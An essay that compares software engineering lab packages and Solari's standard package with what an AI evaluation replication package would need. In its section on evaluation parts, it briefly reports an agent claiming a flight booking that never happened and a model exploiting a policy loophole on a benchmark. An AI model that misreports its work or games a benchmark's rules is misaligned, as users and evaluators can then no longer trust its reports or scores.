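# Standard replication packages for AI evaluations, judged by the record of software engineering lab packages

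## What are a lab package and an AI evaluation made of?

A replication package is a set of files that researchers share so that other people can repeat their study. Software engineering, the study of how people build and maintain programs, has had its own version, the lab package, since the 1990s. A lab package holds the instructions and materials for repeating an experiment, usually one with human participants. *Understanding and Improving Artifact Sharing in Software Engineering Research* (2020) describes these packages as the origin of the code and data that software researchers now publish with their papers.

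An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers and outside testers run evaluations on frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, and publish the scores. Anyone who wants to check such a score needs much the same things as a software engineer checking an experiment: the materials, procedure, marking rules and results. The record of software engineering lab packages is therefore a guide, though an imperfect one, to whether AI evaluations would benefit from a standard package, especially a self-contained one, which a stranger can use without asking the people who made it or fetching parts it does not list. The guide is imperfect mostly because people and models are very different to measure.

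### Why software engineers repeat experiments

*Building Knowledge through Families of Experiments* (Basili, Shull and Lanubile, 1999) argued that a single software engineering experiment rarely settles much, because the result depends on many details of who took part and where. Its cautionary example was a study from 1976, in which Basili and a colleague compared three-person student teams that followed a disciplined programming method with teams and individuals who worked as they pleased. The study was rigorous, but nobody repeated it, so nobody learned whether the findings held for professionals or for teams with a different make-up. The paper proposed running families of experiments, which are sets of experiments and replications with a shared goal and similar design.

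One such family concerned defect-based reading, a method for finding mistakes in a requirements document (the statement of what a program must do). In *Building Knowledge through Families of Software Studies*, an earlier version of the 1999 paper, Basili, Shull and Lanubile listed seven runs of the experiment at five sites. The method worked better than less structured reading for graduate students at the University of Maryland and practitioners at Lucent Technologies. The experimenters found no evidence that it helped undergraduates in Bari, Strathclyde and Linköping. Basili and colleagues suspected that undergraduates lacked the modelling skills the method requires. That is only a hypothesis, since the groups differed in site as well as type of participant, but no single run could have suggested it.

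Brooks, Roper and colleagues (2008) give a more painful example in *Replication's Role in Software Engineering*. In 1986, T. D. Korson had found that programmers took an average of 19.3 minutes to change a program built from separate modules, against 85.9 minutes for the same program written as one block. Brooks and colleagues expected to confirm such a large difference easily. Their participants took 48 minutes with the modular program and 59.1 with the single-block one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

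Part of the problem was bad luck in the random assignment. All nine people who worked on the single-block program had finished in the top twelve on a warm-up task, so the stronger programmers had the harder version. Korson had used the same warm-up task but never published the times for it, although the thesis included the program code, the instructions and each person's timings on the main task. Brooks and colleagues therefore could not compare their participants with the original ones.

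Brooks and colleagues concluded that there is "only one route" for the field, which is to publish lab packages so that other teams can repeat the work. They argued that a journal article has no room for code, questionnaires and raw data, and that confirmation by outsiders carries more weight than confirmation by the original team. They also cited a survey by Sjøberg and colleagues of controlled experiments from 1993 to 2002, which found twenty replications. Outside researchers conducted only nine of them, and six of those nine reportedly failed to confirm the original result.

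The Korson episode is good evidence that a missing detail can cause serious trouble for a replicator (the person or team that repeats a study). It is weaker evidence for "only one route", because Brooks and colleagues did their replication from a doctoral thesis, though the thesis was close to being a package. A more modest claim has better support. *Understanding and Improving Artifact Sharing in Software Engineering Research* reviews 2005 work by Lindvall and colleagues, who found that repeating an experiment from a lab package costs less than designing the replication from scratch, even when the replicator makes small changes.

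### What a package should hold

Basili and colleagues describe a lab package as containing the experiment's design, its materials and procedures, the methods of analysis, and the reasons behind the main design decisions. They included the reasons because replicators have different goals. Someone copying the experiment as closely as possible can manage with the materials and procedure, while someone trying to fix a weakness in the design needs a frank account of its weaknesses. A replicator who changes the method under study also needs the original team's reasons, to tell which details matter. Researchers testing a broader theory need to know which related experiments exist, so Basili and colleagues wanted packages to link to one another and hoped they would be "living documents", updated as knowledge grew.

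In *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*, Lott and Rombach (1996) described one experiment in enough detail to serve as an example, and put its materials online as a lab package. Erik Kamsties and Christopher Lott had run the experiment twice at the University of Kaiserslautern, with 27 students and then with 23. They wanted to know which of three techniques finds faults in a program best: reading the code, testing the program against its specification (functional testing), or writing tests that exercise every branch of the code (structural testing).

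The materials were three C programs of 260 to 282 lines each, which contained 11, 14 and 11 known faults in the second run. Students recorded their times on forms. Training consisted of lectures followed by practice on three shorter programs. The second run split the students at random into six groups, arranged so that each student used every technique once and saw every program once. All students worked on the same program on the same day, so that nobody could pass on tips about a program others had yet to see.

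The sessions took place in monitored rooms over three days of one week. The procedure specified the order in which students received their materials. Code readers, for instance, got the source code first and saw the official specification only after writing their own description of what the program did. Each student committed between 15 and 21 hours, including training.

When marking the students' work, the researchers counted a failure only if a student's test had revealed it and the student had written it down. They credited a student with locating a fault only if the student had first revealed a failure that the fault caused, because otherwise the student might have found it by chance. Their main statistical method was analysis of variance, a standard check on whether differences between groups are larger than chance would produce. The techniques did not differ significantly in the share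 of failures that students observed, although functional testers were the fastest. On average, the students caught only half of the known defects.

Marking can take more time than any other task. In *Evaluación del Uso de un Paquete de Laboratorio en una Replicación Experimental*, Solari, Apa and Vegas reported that a later experiment of the same kind, with 63 participants, took 139 person-hours. Marking the forms took 46.6 of those hours, preparing the materials took 34.4, and running the sessions took 21.5.

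### The parts of an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation has similar parts, but software fills most of the roles that people had in the experiment. In a test of a customer-service agent that books flights, the test items are requests from imaginary customers, each with a correct resolution. The prompt is the text sent to the model with each item, such as its instructions and the airline's policy. Another part is the model itself, in a particular version, with settings that control, for example, how randomly it chooses words and how long it may reason before it answers.

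A model by itself only produces output such as text. To book a flight, it needs tools to search and change the airline's database. It also needs a scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns so that it can act as an agent. The harness is the software that feeds test items to the model, collects its answers and computes scores. It tests the model and scaffold together. The two terms are easy to confuse, and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "agent harness" as another name for the scaffold.

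A fault in the harness can look like a change in the model. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that appeared to have improved on a database task. The way it usually wrote queries avoided a defect in the harness, and much of the improvement disappeared after an Anthropic engineer fixed the defect.

The scorer is the rule, test program or judging model that turns an answer into a score. Its accuracy depends heavily on what it checks. Anthropic points out that an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. A scorer that reads only the message will count this as a success. A scorer can also wrongly record a failure, as happened when Claude Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking task in the benchmark τ²-bench by finding a loophole in the policy.

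The last component is aggregation, which turns many scores into one number. Suppose a model makes three attempts at every item and has a 50% chance of success on each attempt. The average score is 50%. If the evaluators count an item as solved when any of the three attempts succeeds, they report about 87.5%, and if they require all three to succeed, they report about 12.5%. The model's behaviour is the same in each case, so a score means very little without its aggregation rule.

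| Part | Experiment with people | AI evaluation | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Programs with known faults | Test items with known answers or checks | Little |
| Instructions | Training and task sheets | Prompt | People interpret instructions and stray from them; a prompt is an exact text that anyone can copy |
| Who or what takes the test | Participants | Model and settings, with any scaffold and tools | Nobody can copy a person; a model can run again, but its owner may change or withdraw it |
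| Plan | Design: groups and order of tasks | Number of attempts per item, limits on time and cost | People remember earlier tasks; a model with no stored memory starts each attempt afresh |
| Running the test | Sessions in monitored rooms | Harness | A package can contain the harness, but only a description of the session |
| Record | Forms and handed-in work | Saved outputs | Software can log every step; forms hold what people chose to write down |
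| Marking | Researchers apply counting rules | Scorer | A fixed program gives the same mark every time; researchers and judging models may not |
| Analysis | Statistical tests | Aggregation | Little |

The row about who or what takes the test matters most. Brooks and colleagues argued that exact replication is unattainable, partly because every participant is unique, and cited studies in which programmers' abilities differed by ratios ranging from 4:1 to 25:1. AI evaluations can avoid this problem when a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that define it, because anyone can keep a copy and test the identical model years later. Many frontier models, however, are available only through their owner's online service, and a replication package cannot restore a version that the owner has retired.

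### Reproduction and replication

"Repeating a study" can mean reproducing it or replicating it, and the two require different files. In *A Procedure and Guidelines for Analyzing Groups of Software Engineering Replications*, Santos, Vegas and colleagues distinguish them by where the data come from. A reproduction applies the original analysis to the original raw data and should produce the same results. A replication reruns the study, with or without deliberate changes, and generates new data.

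Suppose a developer reports that a model answered 71% of 500 questions correctly, and publishes the per-item results, meaning the model's output and score on each question. Rescoring those saved answers is a reproduction. It requires the answers, the scorer and the aggregation rule, but no access to the model. If the scorer is a fixed program the result should be 71% again, and any other figure points to a mistake in the files or the arithmetic. (A judging model may mark the same answer differently on a second reading, so there a small discrepancy proves less.)

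Putting the 500 questions to the model again is a replication. It requires the prompt, the settings, the harness, any scaffold and tools, and a model that still exists. The score will probably move a little. If the model gets each of 100 questions right half the time, and its answers to the rest never vary, chance alone will typically shift the total by about five questions, or one percentage point. A second result of 70% would be no reason to doubt the first.

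Reproduction takes far fewer resources than replication, but it keeps every flaw in how the answers were generated. If the harness cut off long answers, rescoring the truncated text will give the same wrong number. A replication with the same harness will probably repeat the flaw. To find the problem, a replicator has to change the harness or at least inspect it, which is why Basili and colleagues wanted packages to explain design decisions as well as supply materials.

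Reviews of the lab packages that software engineers shared found three gaps. The packages had no common structure, so replicators had to learn how each team had organized its materials. They offered little guidance on carrying out the study, leaving out much of the original researchers' tacit knowledge about running it. They also contained no record of previous replications. This information is hard to gather because, as *Adoption of Software Product Lines for Managing Experiment Replications* notes, replicators follow no formal protocol for reusing experimental materials.

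## What was missing from software engineering lab packages?

The three gaps come from a comparison of published lab packages that Martín Solari and Sira Vegas presented at a workshop in 2006. *Construcción de un Paquete de Laboratorio para un Experimento* (Apa, Solari and colleagues, 2011) summarises the findings. The packages concentrated on operating materials, such as the programs that participants examine and the forms they fill in, and covered other stages of a replication, such as planning and analysis, less thoroughly. Only one package included information about earlier replications. The packages had no uniform structure, and their contents were in various formats.

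Apa and colleagues do not say how many packages were in the comparison. This matters most for the finding about replications, since one exception among five packages is a much larger share than one among fifty. Solari also later designed a standard lab package as a remedy, and Vegas helped test it, so neither was a disinterested judge. However, other evidence supports their diagnosis, and some of it helps explain how the gaps arose.

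### Materials without instructions

Operating materials are the easiest part of an experiment to share because they already exist as files, but they help with only part of a replicator's job. According to Apa and colleagues, the replicator must also recreate the original conditions, adapt the design to a new site, analyse the results and combine them with earlier ones. Failing at any of these tasks can ruin the whole study.

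Adapting the design is risky for anyone who does not know the reasons behind it. The Kaiserslautern experiment, for instance, kept all students on the same program each day to stop them passing on tips. If a replicator's room were too small for the whole class and half the students had to come a day later, a replicator with only the programs and forms would see nothing wrong with giving both halves the same program. The second half might then hear about the faults in advance and do better for a reason unrelated to the testing techniques. A sentence in the package explaining why students worked on the same program each day would prevent this.

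Lab packages could also lack detail about the analysis. *Reading Techniques for Object-Oriented Frameworks*, a lab package from the University of Maryland, describes ways for developers to learn an object-oriented framework (a reusable skeleton on which they build their own programs). The researchers had used the techniques in a study of student projects, which was meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them. The package describes the analysis briefly and refers readers to other documents for fuller information. Another team could teach the techniques to a new class, but it would need those documents to learn how the researchers got from their observations to their hypotheses. If the documents disappear, the package will lose much of its value.

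Apa and colleagues packaged an experiment they had run at the University of the Republic in Uruguay to compare techniques for checking small units of a program. Information about the experiment was spread across student dissertations, technical reports, spreadsheets, databases, emails and the researchers' memories. They estimated that existing documents supplied about 90% of the text describing a replication from 2008, but only about 60% of the text explaining the experiment in general and how to repeat it. These rough figures come from a single case, but they suggest that researchers write down what they did more readily than what somebody else would need to do. The person who filled in the rest had been on the original team, an advantage an outside replicator would not have had.

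Apa and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers tried to capture this tacit knowledge by adding acceptable alternative designs, and the reasons for each procedure, to the package. They also cite a comparison by Juristo and colleagues of several replications in which the original researchers and the replicators communicated in different ways, including meetings, follow-up questions and various kinds of lab package. Juristo and colleagues concluded that one route to a successful replication is a detailed package backed by a minimum of communication between the teams. This is mildly discouraging for anyone who wants a fully self-contained package, at least for experiments with people.

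### A standard that came before the diagnosis

Lab packages lacked a common structure despite proposals for one. In 2001, Conradi's *Experimental packages* had already set out a document standard for a library of experiments, with separate document types for the participants' instructions, the researchers' lab manual, data forms, raw results, analysis, and the combined results of a family of experiments. It also defined roles, including a replicator, an "aggregator" and librarians, and set quality assurance rules for using and changing the library.

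In principle, this scheme addressed all three gaps five years before Solari and Vegas described them. Packages still had no uniform structure in 2006, so having a standard was evidently not enough to make researchers follow it. They may not have known about it, or may have seen no benefit in reorganising files they already understood. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the original team has to do the work of tidying a package while most of the benefit goes to other people.

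The problem gets worse over time. Solari and colleagues describe a series of defect-detection experiments, more than ten years old, whose materials and instructions had kept changing to suit each new setting. A replicator needs to know which version of a form went with which version of a program, and which results came from that combination. They can't work this out from a folder that contains only the latest files.

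Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) report in *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* that Solari and other colleagues later analysed seven lab packages, identified common structural patterns and derived a reference model from them. The packages had apparently held many of the same things, though they were untidy in different ways. *Content and structure of laboratory packages for software engineering experiments* later proposed a standard.

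### Did the gaps last?

The closest successor to the 2006 comparison is a study of experiments with human participants. Its *Supplemental Material* (Guevara-Vega et al., 2024) lists 106 journal studies and 12 research artifacts from conferences, along with a separate dataset on problems in the artifacts. "Artifact" is the current term for any data, code or document that researchers share with a paper. The study proposes a structure based on the badges of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. Conferences award them to papers whose artifacts are, for example, available or reusable.

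Eighteen years after Solari and Vegas, researchers were still proposing a structure for the same kind of package. Tying the structure to badges is sensible because it rewards authors for following it, whereas Conradi's scheme relied on librarians and rules.

Most other recent surveys cover computational studies, which have no participants to train or sessions to supervise, so these surveys cannot show whether lab packages in the original sense improved. But computational studies are more like AI evaluations. They are also a tougher test of researchers' habits in one respect, because a procedure carried out mostly by a computer should be fairly easy to write down.

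Sharing has become much more common. Muttakin and colleagues examined all 1,372 research papers from the International Conference on Software Engineering between 2015 and 2024. In 2015, 47 of 84 papers linked to a replication package, and only 17 of those packages were still accessible when the researchers checked. In 2024, 213 of 234 papers linked to a package, and 200 of those packages were accessible. Part of the improvement in accessibility is due to age, because the 2015 links had about nine more years to break. Age does not affect the share of papers with a link, which rose from 56% to 91%.

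The instructions inside the packages had not become uniform. Muttakin and colleagues found documentation in "README" files, in plain text files and in notes within the code, and many packages had no instructions for running them at all. Some did not even state which operating system they needed. In those cases the researchers made an educated guess and used the latest long-term version available two years before the paper came out, on the theory that the authors had probably started work around then. (Whether the packages then ran is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

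Other parts of the field look worse. *Requirements Quality Research Artifacts* (Frattini, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that most datasets and programs from research on the quality of requirements documents are no longer available or were never released. In a 2021 study of software engineering research that uses deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, Liu and colleagues found that about 62% of papers shared no artifacts that would help reproduce or replicate the work (cited in Cordeiro and Oliveira Jr, *Reviewing Reproducibility in Software Engineering Research*).

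The most detailed figures on what packages contain come from a review of research that mines software repositories, which studies the records of existing software projects on sites such as GitHub. *How are Software Repositories Mined?* (Tutko, Mockus and Henley, 2022) reviewed 286 such papers from three conferences between 2018 and 2020. It found that 217 shared a replication package, though it counted even a dataset with no explanation as one.

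Twelve of the 217 links did not work. In the remaining 205 packages, the contents were as follows:

| Content | Packages that had it | Share of the 205 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 183 | 89.3% |
| Scripts (the programs that collect or process data) | 145 | 70.7% |
| Other resources, such as a ready-made computing environment | 115 | 56.1% |

The papers did not reliably describe these contents. Only 122 of the 217 (56.2%) mentioned sharing scripts, although more than that shared them. This is a small failing, but a reader relying on the paper could easily conclude that there was no code to look for.

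The pattern is similar to the one from 2006, with data in place of programs and forms. Researchers usually share the material but less often the means of using it. The papers often lacked the missing details too. Tutko and colleagues found that 94 of the 286 papers gave no information on how the researchers had retrieved their data, and 175 did not give the date when they had selected it. The date matters because many researchers choose projects by popularity, and applying the same rule three years later will produce a different list of projects and perhaps a different result.

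Tutko and colleagues acknowledge that a package can supply what its paper leaves out. They checked what kinds of material the packages held but did not study them in depth, so the packages may well contain some of the missing dates. But 29 of the 94 papers with no information on retrieval had no package either. These papers were somewhat less likely to have a package than the rest (69% against 79%, by the study's counts), so sharing tended to accompany careful reporting and did not make up for its absence.

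Tutko and colleagues responded with a list of questions for authors to answer about where their data came from, when and by what criteria they selected it, how they filtered it, and which scripts or tools they used at each step. Such a list deals directly with the shortage of guidance on planning and carrying out a study. A standard folder layout does not, because a package can follow it and still omit the date the data was selected.

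### Replications that are hard to find

When lab packages leave out earlier replications, a replicator may repeat a variation that somebody else has already tried, and the original result becomes harder to interpret. *Understanding and Improving Artifact Sharing in Software Engineering Research* cites a 2008 argument by Shull and colleagues that lab packages let researchers check a result with little effort and learn which sources of variation affect it. Learning about variation requires comparing several sets of results, with notes on what differed between them, but a package that describes only the original experiment has one set.

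Software engineers published at least 133 replications of 72 original studies between 1994 and 2010, so there was plenty to record. When a published replication is missing from the package it came from, the straightforward remedy is for somebody to add it, and the package needs a place for it. Basili and colleagues had such additions in mind when they called for "living documents".

The difficulty is keeping a package up to date, even for people who care about the problem. The Uruguayan experiment that Apa and colleagues packaged had replications in 2008 and 2009. They built the first version of the package around the 2008 replication and planned to add others later. That was a reasonable way to start, but the package was designed partly to keep a record of replications, and its first version had an incomplete one.

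However, a package's owner cannot add a replication without recognising it as one. In *Rethinking Replication in Software Engineering*, Mäntylä, Lassenius and Vanhanen reviewed the 55 papers published in 2009 in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, a leading journal, and judged six of them (11%) to be replications. None of the six was described as a replication in its own text.

One of the six was by Mäntylä and Lassenius themselves. Earlier research had suggested that about 75% of the defects reviewers find in code affect how easily programmers can change it later, not whether it works. They confirmed this with 759 defects from reviews by professional developers and students, but did not call their study a replication. They later accepted that they should have used the word for at least part of it.

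Mäntylä and colleagues suspected that authors avoid the label "replication" because journals prize novelty. They wrote to the researchers behind the other five papers to ask, and received replies about two. Neither reply gave that reason, though few authors would want to admit it. Koru considered the earlier studies on his topic so flawed that he did not regard his own as a replication of them. Kemerer and Paulk thought a replication should mirror the original as closely as possible, and that reaching a similar finding by other means did not qualify. On this evidence, disagreement over what "replication" means is at least as good an explanation as fear of seeming unoriginal.

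The count of six also depends on a broad definition of replication. Mäntylä and colleagues included a paper if at least half of its research questions matched earlier ones and it collected data by the same general method, even if it analysed the data differently. They admitted that these decisions were hard to make. They covered one year of one journal, and none of the six papers was an experiment, so no traditional lab package would have listed them. Sjøberg and colleagues surveyed only controlled experiments and found twenty replications in a pool of 5,435 articles. The two counts do not conflict, because they measure different things, but they show how much the apparent number of replications depends on how they are counted.

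Searching by keyword does not solve the problem. When Mäntylä and colleagues searched the same journal's papers from 1987 to 2008 for "replication", they got 25 results. Most were about copying data between computers, and only two reported replications of earlier studies. Related terms are no more reliable. Of the 25 studies on reproducibility that Cordeiro and Oliveira Jr reviewed, only nine defined it. One defined it as the chance that a software failure would happen again under the same workload, and another as confirmation of a published result by a different team with a different setup.

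A new folder in the package will do little for replications that go by another name. Authors would need to agree on terms and state which earlier study they are repeating, ideally with a machine-readable link. If editors count the label "replication" against a paper, they would need to stop, but Mäntylä and colleagues did not survey any editors to find out whether they do.

Some replications go unpublished. Mäntylä and colleagues note that there are no official statistics on these, so it is hard to tell whether journals reject many sound replications or receive few. A lab package could help by giving replicators somewhere to put a short report and their data without persuading a journal that the work is new. They would still have to write the report, probably for little credit, and someone would have to check it and add it to the package.

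## What did the proposed standard lab package contain, and did it help?

Martín Solari drafted a standard for lab packages at Universidad ORT Uruguay in 2010. He and several colleagues tried it on real experiments over the following years and reported the results in 2018 in *Content and structure of laboratory packages for software engineering experiments*. Solari and colleagues described the standard in 2011 as having three parts: a general description of what a package should contain, a template for researchers to fill in, and a checklist for reviewing the result.

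### The seven modules

The template divides a package into seven modules. Solari expected people to use a package like a technical manual, looking things up as needed, so each module supports a particular part of the work.

| Module | What it holds | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | An opening overview | No common structure |
| Theory | The ideas behind the experiment, for use in running it and interpreting the results | Little guidance |
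| Education | Materials for training the participants | Little guidance |
| Experiment | A general account of the experiment, instructions for each stage, and the operating materials and tools | Little guidance |
| Evolution | A summary of every study so far, showing which version of the experiment each one used | No record of replications |
| Replications | A report on each replication | No record of replications |
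| Aggregations | Analyses that combine the results of several replications | No record of replications |

The template itself is the main remedy for the lack of a common structure. If every team used it, a replicator who had worked with one package would know where to look in the next.

The experiment module gives the most guidance, with instructions for planning, design, running the sessions and analysis. In a package for the Kaiserslautern experiment, this module would explain why all students had to work on the same program each day. Apa and colleagues add that the standard lists the tasks in a replication and estimates the hours each will take, so that a replicator can judge whether they have time for the study before starting it.

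The modules that explain the experiment in general are separate from those that report particular studies. This makes a package easier to keep up to date, because someone who completes a replication can add a report and update the summary in the evolution module without rewriting the instructions.

The checklist covers whether the text is organised around the replicator's tasks, whether the operating materials are in order, whether the package supports the whole experimental process, and whether the format and writing are clear. A reviewer can check all of these by reading the package, but it is harder to find out whether a stranger can run the experiment. Apa and colleagues mention a more direct method that Mendonça and others proposed in 2006, in which researchers run a pilot study from each new package, observe what goes wrong and correct the package before releasing it.

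### The cost of building one

Apa and colleagues documented their own experiment in Uruguay in a package that followed Solari's standard. The work took 70 hours: 44 writing the main document, 11.5 in meetings, 8 studying the standard, and 6.5 preparing the attached materials.

Although the person who wrote the package came from the original team, the work still took ten meetings with the standard's designer. Three were about what the template was asking for, four reviewed drafts and dealt with specific doubts, and three dealt with corrections. In other words, the standard was not self-contained in 2011. Its section on replications caused the most confusion, because the template did not make clear whether to describe past replications there or leave a form for future ones. (Solari's team then clarified that it was for both.)

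Existing documents supplied 60% to 90% of the text, depending on the module, but this text still needed work. Much of it came from two student dissertations of about 100 pages each, which were written for examiners rather than replicators. Other documents were written for the researchers themselves, who already knew how the experiment worked.

The researchers supplied the rest from memory, more than a year after the experiment. They had not written instructions for running the sessions, notes on incidents or instructions for the statistical analysis during the experiment. The lead researcher had to explain the thinking behind the study, and assistants had to recall how the sessions had gone. Apa and colleagues thought some useful information had probably been lost by then, and strongly recommended writing the package while the experiment is under way.

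They also had to generalise the design, because the 2008 documents described one arrangement of groups and techniques. A replicator with a different number of participants would need to know which features could change. Working this out took more effort than describing a single replication would have.

The team left seven of the template's 35 sections and subsections unused or unfinished and added four of its own. The most important additions were a section on experimental theory and a description of the experiment's context. The team also suggested marking which sections are compulsory, because it had spent time documenting secondary matters early in the work.

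Apa and colleagues concluded that the standard was workable and complete. They showed fairly convincingly that a team can fill in the template for a real experiment, though they acknowledged that their experiment resembled the ones Solari had based the standard on. The package's only reviewers were the standard's designer and the experiment's lead researcher, so the study did not test whether the package helped anyone.

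### A newcomer's trial

Solari and colleagues carried out that test in November and December 2010 at the Polytechnic University of Madrid, in a replication they call UPM 2011. The experiment compared defect detection techniques and belonged to the long series whose materials had kept changing. UPM 2011 was the first replication in the series to use a package that followed the standard. A researcher with no prior knowledge of the experiment ran it during a software verification course, so she could not fill gaps in the package from memory.

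The replication took 139 person-hours, against the package's estimate of 59:

| Task | Estimated hours | Actual hours |
|---|---|---|
| Preparatory meeting | 3 | 2.0 |
| Studying the package and making a first plan | 8 | 10.0 |
| Defining the study and adapting the design | 8 | 8.7 |
| Checking the design and resolving doubts | 5 | 15.8 |
| Preparing materials | 8 | 34.4 |
| Running the sessions | 6 | 21.5 |
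| Marking the forms | 21 | 46.6 |
| **Total** | **59** | **139.0** |

Solari and colleagues attribute the excess to the size and complexity of this replication. The estimate assumed 35 participants and one round of the exercise, but the trial had 63 participants and two rounds, one using C programs and the other Java. Participants could also work in English or Spanish, which meant preparing forms, specifications and source code in both. The design had to balance the students' preferred programming language and previous training, so it needed more checking.

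The figures mostly support this explanation. Marking took about 44 minutes per participant, against an estimate of 36, so most of the extra marking time was due to the larger class. Preparing materials took roughly four times as long as expected, which is plausible for two programming languages and two human languages. The replicator's early tasks (meeting the team, reading the package and planning the study) took 20.7 hours, against an estimate of 19.

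But the hours spent checking the design and resolving doubts are harder to excuse, because good instructions should reduce this work, and it took three times as long as estimated. A complicated design may fully explain the overrun. But a replicator who has to adapt an experiment to an awkward site most needs the package's help, and the evaluators rated this package as only partly adaptable because the replicator here had to use material from outside it.

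The evaluation relied on a questionnaire, the documents and messages from the replication, and a record of incidents, meaning anything that caused doubt or got in the way. The package's usability ratings were good, but they came from one person, the replicator. She rated nine aspects, with 5 as the best score, and gave three 5s (for clarity, concreteness and organisation), five 4s and one 3. The 3 was for how easily she could retrieve information. The instructions and the operating materials were in separate files, and she had trouble moving between them.

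Solari and colleagues also graded the depth of the instructions for nine parts of the process. Six parts got the top grade, meaning the package explained the reasons for its instructions. The instructions were less thorough for the two tasks that took the most time. Preparing materials got the middle grade, and marking got the lowest. The team proposed clearer marking criteria, and formulas to adjust the estimated hours to the number of programs, techniques and participants.

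Their paper's summary reports positive results for efficiency. The evidence for this is weak, because the replication took about four person-weeks, more than others the team had evaluated in the same family. The favourable part of the efficiency rating was based on the replicator's feeling that the work had not been arduous and that the package had let her estimate it roughly in advance, though her estimate was less than half the actual total. This replication was also bigger and more complicated, so it should have taken longer, and the extra hours do not show that the package failed. To measure any time saved, the team would have needed a similar replication done without the package.

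The results on effectiveness are better. The team recorded no incidents that affected the sessions or the marking, and judged the errors that occurred to be slight. They concluded that the replicator had fully recreated the planned conditions. But they wrote the paper before anyone had analysed the data, so they could not say whether the results were comparable with earlier ones. They also wrote that the package resolved the replicator's doubts "together with other instruments of communication" (translated from Spanish), so the trial tested the package with people available to explain it.

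The trial also showed that the package had no formal system for finding earlier versions of the materials or tracing what had changed, which was a problem because the latest version is not always the best one for a particular site. Solari and colleagues wanted to add such a system but worried that it would make the package too complicated to use.

A later project managed experiment replications as a "product line", a method software companies sometimes use for related programs. A product line has a stock of common parts, a stock of variable parts, and rules about which combinations work. *Adoption of Software Product Lines for Managing Experiment Replications* applies this to experiments by modeling which materials all replications share, which ones vary, and which configurations are valid. The researchers found the product line useful for managing replications of a quasi-experiment, a study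 without random assignment. The approach suits a large family of experiments with many variants, but it would be excessive for an experiment that has had one replication.

### Does a standard package save effort?

*Content and structure of laboratory packages for software engineering experiments* provides the broadest evidence. The researchers evaluated seven replications from three families of experiments. A different person, new to the experiment, ran each replication. In the early rounds, the researchers recorded incidents and designed the package's structure to prevent them. In the later rounds, they checked the structure and extended it to other experiments. They concluded that the packages made the replications easier and that the standard "reduces the effort currently required" to replicate software engineering experiments.

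The study rightly used newcomers to test a document meant to replace inside knowledge. It based the design on recorded incidents, which is better than guessing what replicators need. Its three families are also a broader sample than the single experiment in each of the 2011 papers.

The claim about effort is less secure, because nobody assigned replicators at random to work with or without the standard package. The package developed during the study, so a comparison of early and late replications would also reflect other changes over time, such as the experiments' owners getting more practice in explaining them and the materials being corrected further. Replicators' abilities may also vary as widely as programmers' do, and seven people are too few for such differences to average out.

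The evaluators were also judging their own work. Universidad ORT Uruguay's *Article by a professor published in Information and Software Technology* (2018) lists Solari, Sira Vegas and Natalia Juristo as the study's authors. Solari designed the standard, and Vegas and Juristo had spent years running one of the experiments that used it. This does not make the findings wrong, but some of the measures in the 2011 evaluation, such as the severity of an error or the depth of an instruction, required judgement, and the evaluators could easily have been a little generous without intending to be.

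A fairer test would have several newcomers replicate the same experiment with the same operating materials. A randomly chosen half would also get the standard package, and the rest would get the files as the original team had left them. Someone who did not know who had which version would count the hours and errors. At around 100 hours per replication, eight replications would take about 800 hours, which helps to explain why researchers have relied on weaker comparisons.

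Even if a standard package saves replicators time, writing it might take longer than the total time saved. The replicator in Madrid spent about 21 hours meeting the team, reading the package and planning. If this work would have taken twice as long without a standard package, the package would have saved her 21 hours. At that rate, a package that took 70 hours to write, as the Uruguayan one did, would need four replications to save more time than it took to write. Between 1994 and 2010, software engineering studies with published replications averaged fewer than two each. This rough calculation ignores the value of avoiding mistakes, which may well be the larger benefit, and a team that wrote its package during the experiment would probably need fewer than 70 hours. But it suggests that a standard makes the most sense for studies that many people will want to repeat.

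### Can a package replace the people who wrote it?

The replicator in Madrid could ask for help, but a self-contained package would have to work without it. Software engineers had doubted that this was possible since at least 2002, when Shull, Basili and colleagues reported in *Replicating software engineering experiments* that passing on experimental know-how could be difficult even with a well-specified package. Their paper drew on a collaboration between Brazilian and American researchers that had begun in 1999. A team in Brazil used a lab package to replicate an experiment on perspective-based reading, in which each reviewer checks a document from the point of view of one of its users, such as a tester.

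The obstacle was tacit knowledge, which Shull, Mendonca and colleagues (2004) analysed in *Knowledge-sharing issues in experimental software engineering* using a model from management research by Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi. In that model, people can write tacit knowledge down, learn from documents until the knowledge becomes second nature, or pass it on directly by working together. A lab package relies on documents, but the collaboration also used workshops, email, web portals and a shared store of knowledge.

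*Investigation of the Activities Performed by Experimental Researchers* (2025) suggests one reason why written documentation leaves things out. For this study, researchers interviewed and observed members of an experimental software engineering group and read its internal documents. The group's work followed the textbook account of an experiment in outline, but often differed from it in specialised tasks such as coordination and documentation. The group also had more activities and more distinct roles than textbooks describe. A template organised by textbook stages may therefore have no obvious place for some of what researchers do. The study covered only one group, and its authors planned to survey others.

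In *Analysis of the influence of communication between researchers on experiment replication* (2006), Vegas, Juristo and colleagues compared three replications of one experiment in which researchers had communicated in different ways. They pointed out that a new site is almost never identical to the original, so a replicator has to change something and needs to know what is safe to change. Apa and colleagues conclude from this line of research in favor of a detailed package with a minimum of communication, which leaves open how much communication is enough.

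Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2013), in *A process for managing interaction between experimenters to get useful similar replications*, proposed an adaptation meeting, where the original and replicating teams fit the experiment to the new site; phone or email contact for questions during the replication; and a combination meeting afterwards to compare the results and work out why they differ. They tried the process at three universities, in Valencia, Seville and Uruguay.

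The experiment again compared code reading, functional testing and structural testing. The researchers in Madrid had already run it five times with consistent results. Their package was extensive enough to be a reasonable test of whether documents alone are enough for a replication. It contained a script of the experimenters' tasks, the programs with and without defects, descriptions of every fault, instruction sheets, forms, and examples of completed forms. For training, it had 100 pages of lecture notes, slides, and practice programs with solutions.

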